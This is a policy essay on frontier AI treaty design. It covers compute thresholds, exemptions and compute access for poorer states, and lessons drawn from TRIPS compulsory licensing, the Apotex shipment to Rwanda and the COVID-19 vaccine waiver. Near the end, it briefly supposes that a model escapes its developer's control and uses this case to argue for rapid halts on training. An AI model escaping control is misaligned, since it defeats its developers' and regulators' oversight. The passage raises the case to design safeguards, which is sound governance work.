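Most countries train no frontier models, so a compute threshold would exempt them without the treaty having to name them. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) proposes binding duties only for models that took 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP to train and also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. States would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and decide the rest for themselves. Stauffacher's precedent is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments set shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the world economy and left other banks to national regulators. Those governments also combined a bank's size with judgement in deciding which banks to cover. An AI model's abilities could be judged only after training, so compute alone would trigger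 oversight.

A threshold applies to the same training run in every country, whereas a legal exemption for poorer states would exempt every run within their borders, whoever paid for it. The patent exemption for least developed countries attracted some production. The Indian company Cipla, for example, helped set up a factory in Uganda that has made HIV and malaria drugs since 2007, partly because Uganda did not have to enforce patents on them. Other countries' patents limited the effect, because a copy made lawfully in Uganda would still infringe a patent in France. There would be no such barrier for a model trained in an exempt country, because people in France could use it over the internet.

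Moving a training run to an exempt country would not be very hard. Many poor countries could supply the 16 megawatts that a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs by building a dedicated power plant, and the engineers could stay at home. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that researchers on catastrophic AI risk paid too little attention to countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil. It argues that such countries' domestic rules would matter if companies trained models in data centres there, if powerful open models remained available for others to modify, or if developers kept hiring people there to rate models' answers. The paper predates most current AI data centres, and its argument about data centres now looks stronger.

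There are three obvious ways to define who is exempt.

| Basis | Who would qualify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Income | the countries on the UN list | a rich developer could build in one of them |
| Capability | any state without a large data centre or training run | depends on finding the data centre |
| Dated schedule | a group of states until a fixed year | better algorithms make the gap more dangerous every year |

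Income is easy to check but is a poor guide to risk. The United Arab Emirates is rich and depends on imported chips, while India is much poorer and has a large software industry. Letting countries classify themselves as developing, as the WTO does, would be worse, since China long claimed that status there. But China had to apply TRIPS immediately when it joined in 2001, so negotiators can refuse a delay to a state whose conduct matters.

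Capability is a better basis for exemptions, because the exemption ends when the risk appears. But inspectors need to be able to check that a state still qualifies. Since the 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency has let states with very little nuclear material suspend most inspection duties. It tightened the arrangement in 2005 because the old version left it unable to check this. Saudi Arabia, which was building a research reactor, kept the old version until the end of 2024. An AI treaty should therefore require every state to declare its advanced chips and admit inspectors in case of doubt, even if it is exempt from everything else.

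Giving poorer countries a later date to comply with the limit itself would be dangerous. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the slowest rate in the estimates given earlier, then after a five-year delay a result that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²³. That is about 50 chips running for 100 days, instead of 12,000. Delays make more sense for building institutions, because a government needs time to pass a licensing law and hire people who can examine a model. Waiting does no harm if the country has nothing to license.

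TRIPS applied some duties to everyone at once and the rest later. An AI treaty could similarly apply the ban on oversized training runs and the chip register from the first day, but require a regulator only once a country hosts a data centre above a set size.

India's defeat over the mailbox shows how a chip register could fail. Suppose a ministry wrote to data centre owners asking them to report their chips, but a commercial secrecy law barred officials from passing the reports abroad. An owner could go to court and win, so the register would lack a sound legal basis even if every owner had so far cooperated.

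The treaty could also apply to developers by nationality instead of by location. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to extend its criminal law to its own citizens' conduct anywhere. If the United States and China did the same for their citizens and companies, American and Chinese developers would gain little by training in an exempt country. A company could still move its headquarters to an exempt country, and other states would then need to restrict trade with that country or its access to chips.

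### What poorer states could ask for in return

Countries without frontier developers have reason to want something in return for joining. They would have to admit inspectors and turn away investors, while the limits would mostly protect American and Chinese companies from competition. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance, and argues that most nations will reject binding rules that look like rich countries trying to stop others from catching up. The World Internet Conference report lists differences in development among the obstacles to cooperation on AI.

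Abungu and colleagues think poorer countries can shape treaties as well as sign them. Coalitions of these countries changed the debate over TRIPS by arguing that public health came before patents, and they also influenced the climate negotiations. The paper suggests that if these countries decided highly capable AI was essential to their development, limits would be much harder to agree on. The leading powers therefore have a practical reason to offer them other benefits early.

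Access to computing is the most common request. Renting a thousand H100 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 million a year, which several countries could split. Stauffacher recommends such regional pools, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, partly for security reasons. In June 2026, attacks on large data centres in the Gulf disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

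But a pool of that size could be used to break a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would need monitoring. Stauffacher's first preference, that countries adapt existing open models to their own languages, farms and clinics, avoids most of this problem and costs far less than training new models. The open models would have to be safe to release, however, and a strict treaty might forbid releasing the best of them.

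Safety testing capacity would let a government judge a foreign model before its hospitals or banks depended on it. Experience with TRIPS suggests that the source of advice matters. A testing institute that relied on American developers for staff and software might follow their lead, as some patent offices followed WIPO's. Recipient countries could choose their own advisers and pay them from a common fund. A regional institute would spread the cost, but governments should be able to debate its decisions at home before applying them, which OAPI's members often could not do.

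A vote would be less useful to a country without the staff to use it, so Stauffacher wants rich countries to fund the participation of officials and researchers from developing countries, including a lasting presence in Geneva. The least developed countries gained more from the word "shall" in TRIPS, which entitled them to extensions, than from their seats on the TRIPS Council, which works by consensus. In an AI treaty, a guaranteed amount of computing time would similarly help them more than a promise to consult them.

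Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states gave up weapons in return for peaceful technology. Stauffacher warns that much of the global South thinks this bargain has been poorly honoured, and argues that access to AI should be "real, funded, and early". The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came closer to this. Its 1987 text gave developing countries that used few of the banned chemicals ten more years to comply. It also restricted trade with non-members so that factories would gain little by moving there. A fund set up in 1990 has since paid developing countries more than $3 billion to change their equipment. The amended treaty acknowledges that their ability to comply depends on that money.

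An AI treaty could copy the fund, but the limit on training should not depend on payments into it, because a late payment would then permit a dangerous training run. The treaty could instead suspend the late payer's vote, as the UN Charter does for members two years behind on their dues.

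## Compulsory licences and emergency waivers

When combination drugs for HIV reached rich countries in the mid-1990s, a year's treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000, far more than most African health ministries could pay. TRIPS lets governments get around such prices by issuing a compulsory licence, which allows someone else to make or use a patented invention without the owner's consent.

### What Article 31 allows

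Governments can issue a compulsory licence without an emergency. Article 31 of the TRIPS Agreement regulates the procedure but does not limit the grounds for issuing a licence.

| Condition | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| The applicant must first seek a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms | national emergency, extreme urgency, public non-commercial use, or proven anti-competitive conduct |
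| The government must consider each case on its merits | never |
| The licence must be limited to its purpose, and open to termination once the reasons for it have gone | never |
| The owner must receive adequate payment | never, though anti-competitive conduct can affect the amount |
| The owner can seek independent review | never |
| The goods must go mainly to the domestic market | proven anti-competitive conduct and, since 2003, some exports of medicines |

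An emergency removes only the duty to negotiate with the patent holder first. The rules are stricter for semiconductor patents, which governments may license only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct. A state therefore could not use Article 31 to start a commercial rival to a foreign maker of AI chips.

The domestic-market condition caused the most trouble. Brazil could license a local factory to supply Brazilian patients. Rwanda could issue the same kind of licence, but it had no factory able to make the drugs, and a factory abroad could not make them mainly for Rwanda under a compulsory licence.

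### From Doha to Article 31bis

Drug companies sued South Africa in 1998 over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, and dropped the case in 2001 after worldwide protests. That autumn, during anthrax attacks by post, the US government threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Bayer cut its price by almost half, and the government withdrew the threat. Weber and Mills argue in *A One-Time-Only Combination* (2010) that the episode weakened American demands on countries with far worse epidemics.

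In November 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Qatar adopted the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health. It confirmed that each member may choose its grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency. In paragraph 6, the ministers acknowledged the problem of countries without drug factories and asked the TRIPS Council for an "expeditious solution".

WTO members did not agree on a solution until 30 August 2003, when they adopted a waiver. Under it, a country that cannot make a drug tells the WTO which drug it needs and roughly how much. Another country can then license a manufacturer to produce that amount for export, with distinctive labels or markings that make it harder to divert to richer markets. The patent owner receives payment in the exporting country, at a rate based on the drug's value to the importing country.

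In 2005 members agreed to write the waiver into TRIPS as Article 31bis. The amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of members and did not take effect until 23 January 2017. According to the South Centre, 25 members had still not accepted it by late 2025. The 2003 waiver continues to apply to them.

### Fourteen million tablets for Rwanda

Canada was the first country to announce that it would use the waiver. Apotex, its largest maker of generic drugs, agreed to produce a pill combining three HIV medicines. The dates below come mainly from Canada's statement to the TRIPS Council in October 2010, which the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) published.

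| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2005 | Canada's export law takes effect |
| September 2005 | the cabinet adds the pill to the list of drugs that companies may export |
| June 2006 | Canada's health department finishes its safety review; no country has asked for the pill |
| 13 July 2007 | Apotex asks three patent owners for voluntary licences |
| 19 July 2007 | Rwanda tells the WTO that it wants 15.6 million tablets |
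| 4 September 2007 | Apotex applies for a compulsory licence |
| 19 September 2007 | Canada's patent commissioner grants it |
| October 2007 | Rwanda invites bids from suppliers |
| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships 7,628,000 tablets |

The two shipments totalled 14.4 million tablets, 92% of the authorised 15.6 million. The full amount would have treated about 21,000 people for a year, according to Apotex's *Second shipment of life saving AIDS drug leaving for Africa*. About 33 million people were living with HIV at the time.

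Canada told the TRIPS Council that its system was "efficient, effective and timely" because the legal steps took just over two months. Apotex called the process costly and complicated. Both descriptions are fair, because the two months began only once Apotex had a customer, and it had waited a year for one after the safety review. Rwanda came forward after the Clinton Foundation put it in touch with Apotex.

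### Why the system fell idle

No other country has completed an import under the system. The Government of Canada's *Report on the Statutory Review of Sections 21.01 to 21.19* (2007) found too little evidence to justify changing the law, though critics had already identified many faults. Canadian law required the manufacturer to name the customer and the maximum quantity before it could get a licence, but a government that buys by public tender cannot promise an order in advance. Rwanda held its tender after Canada had granted the licence, so Apotex could have completed the procedure and then lost the sale. It won only after halving its price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2022), a briefing for US lawmakers.

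The orders were also too small to be worth the trouble. A Canadian licence covered one product for one country for two years, and Apotex had offered to charge only for the ingredients. A representative of Canada's generic drug makers said it was "hard to imagine that any sane generic company" would try the system.

Meanwhile, cheaper sources appeared. The Indian company Cipla offered HIV treatment for about $350 a year in 2001, and by 2010 the price of the older combinations had fallen by 99%. Canada told the TRIPS Council that countries now had many other ways to buy drugs. This explains why few countries needed the system for the older medicines, but not why nobody used it for the newer, costlier ones that patients needed once the virus had become resistant.

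Weber and Mills put most weight on governments' fear of outside pressure. Governments told the charity Médecins Sans Frontières that they did not want to identify themselves because of pressure from drug companies and the World Bank. When Thailand licensed an HIV drug, its maker, Abbott Laboratories, held back several new medicines from the Thai market, and the United States then put trade pressure on Thailand. By the end of 2008, fewer than twelve countries had issued compulsory licences even for their own markets, which suggests that the export paperwork was not the main obstacle. Weber worked for a law firm that had Apotex as a client, but that doesn't affect the count of licences.

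The threat of a compulsory licence can also lower prices, as Bayer's price cut shows. That threat worked because the United States had other manufacturers ready to produce the drug. A country with no drug industry can make the same threat only if importing under Article 31bis is a realistic option, and a record of one delivery that took two years to complete makes the threat weak.

Bolivia tried the system during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2021 it told the WTO that it needed 15 million doses of vaccine, which the Canadian company Biolyse hoped to make using Johnson & Johnson's patents. Canada had apparently still not approved the application in August 2022.

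### The COVID-19 vaccine decision

India and South Africa had already proposed a much broader waiver on 2 October 2020. They asked WTO members to suspend TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for anything used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19, until most of the world had been vaccinated. More than a hundred countries supported the proposal, but the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were among those that resisted it.

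In May 2021 the United States backed a waiver for vaccines only. The EU proposed making the existing licences easier to use instead, and its approach largely prevailed. The EU, India, South Africa and the United States reached a compromise in March 2022. Negotiators then argued over whether to exclude China, as the United States wanted. The WTO's *Draft Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), dated 17 June 2022, the day ministers adopted the decision, still has "[pending]" in place of the definition of eligible countries. The final text admits every developing country but encourages those that can already make COVID-19 vaccines to opt out, which China had offered to do.

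The decision came 623 days after the proposal. For comparison, on 25 March 2020, two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the Canadian parliament passed an emergency law that let its own government override patents.

The decision runs for five years and mostly restates what Article 31 already allowed. Governments need not negotiate with the patent owner first, a duty Article 31 had always waived in an emergency, and they may act by decree even without a law on compulsory licences. The main change is that a developing country may export any share of the vaccines it makes under licence to other developing countries, and can report the quantities and destinations afterwards. This would not have helped Bolivia's plan, because only developing countries may export under the decision and Canada is not one.

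No WTO member had used the decision by late September 2023, according to KEI (2023). By the time ministers adopted it, vaccines were no longer scarce. The South African company Aspen, which had a voluntary licence to bottle and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, had reported in the spring of 2022 that it had no orders.

Ministers had also promised to decide within six months whether to cover tests and treatments. WTO's *Paragraph 8 of the Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2024) records that 65 members proposed the extension on 6 December 2022. Others wanted more evidence that patents were a barrier, and members postponed the deadline, first for a few months and then without a new date. They heard more than twenty outside speakers and a briefing on an American government study. The 65 tried again in December 2023 and failed. In February 2024 the TRIPS Council reported that there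 was no consensus and recommended ending the discussion, nine months after the World Health Organization had ended the emergency.

### Needless or too weak

Gervais argued in 2021 that a waiver was probably not legally necessary. A waiver mainly protects a government from losing a WTO case, but panels had become more willing to accept health measures, and few governments would sue another over vaccines in a pandemic. Industry groups argued that shortages of ingredients, weak health systems and public distrust held back vaccination more than patents did. *From Necessity to Flexibility* (2022) argues that circumstances had changed so much by mid-2022 that the waiver might no longer be needed.

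The opposite complaint is that the decision did too little. KEI's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) describes it as a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, and the South Centre's *TRIPS Waiver* (2022) calls it insufficient. Santos Rutschman's *Ministerial Decision on the Trips Agreement (WTO)* (2022) points out that the decision does not cover the trade secrets and practical knowledge that a new manufacturer needs. She still thinks its simpler export rules could be a model for revising Article 31bis.

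Both sides agree that Article 31 already allowed most of what the decision says. The decision also covered vaccines, the products for which patents probably mattered least. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no generic copy of its vaccine reached patients. Suspending the TRIPS rules on trade secrets might not have changed this because, as Gervais notes, it would not have made the secrets public. Antiviral pills are much easier to copy. Pfizer let generic companies supply its pill to 95 countries, but not to Brazil or Thailand, where extending the decision to treatments could have been more useful.

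### Emergencies that call for tighter limits

No frontier AI treaty has an emergency clause in force, so the rest of this section is inference. Under TRIPS, a health emergency gives a government a reason to loosen an obligation. An AI emergency could do the same, for example if a state wanted to train an unusually large model to design a vaccine. The main difference is that an AI emergency could also require tighter limits. If a model escaped its developer's control, other states might want every similar training run to stop until someone had found the cause.

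Suppose twenty states have banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and can change the limit only by consensus. One member asks for an exemption for its vaccine model. After an accident elsewhere, twelve members ask for a 60-day halt to all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. One state objects to each request, and the talks last as long as those on the COVID-19 decision.

| | Exemption for a vaccine model | Halt after an accident |
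|---|---|---|
| During the talks | the model waits | the other runs continue |
| After 623 days | no vaccine model, and the limit is intact | one data centre could have finished six 100-day runs |
| Who might object | a state that suspects a military purpose | a state whose own run is nearly finished |

Requiring consensus favours the status quo. If states cannot agree on the exemption, the safety limit stays in place, although patients may die during the delay, but if they cannot agree on the halt, the dangerous activity continues. A state with 40 days left in its training run could avoid the halt without casting a veto by asking for more evidence, as opponents of the extension to tests and treatments did for over a year.

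Requests for an exemption and requests for a halt therefore need different voting rules. An exemption could require a large majority, with a decision due within perhaps two weeks. A few members or the head of the technical body should be able to start a halt, which should last long enough for an investigation. An emergency cut under MIRI's 2025 draft lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it, so if a company from either country caused the accident, its government could end the cut by withholding acceptance. A better rule would continue the halt unless a majority voted to lift it, up to a fixed maximum of, say, six months.

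Speed also depends on preparation. Canada's health department had to help draft a model letter for Rwanda to send to the WTO, because no country had sent such a notice before. A dangerous training run can finish in less than two weeks, so members of an AI treaty would need to agree in advance on the forms, the contacts at each data centre and the method of confirming a shutdown, and to practise the procedure.

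Deciding who may invoke the clause is harder. The Doha Declaration lets each government decide for itself what counts as an emergency, which is tolerable because the licence mainly affects patent owners, who are compensated. Any state can already halt its own developers, so an AI clause would be worth having because it would also halt developers in other countries, and a state could abuse it to hold back a rival. Article 31 offers some protections against this. A halt could apply only to runs that share the suspected fault, end once the fault was understood, and be open to the same later review and compensation as a pause ordered by inspectors.

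Poor countries have been reluctant to identify themselves to the WTO, and a government would similarly be tempted to stay silent about an accident in one of its own laboratories, because reporting it would invite a halt there while competitors abroad kept training. Halting comparable runs in every member state would remove some of that disadvantage, and keeping the first report confidential would reduce the embarrassment. These measures would not be enough if the government wanted to finish the model, so inspectors and laboratory staff should also be able to raise the alarm.
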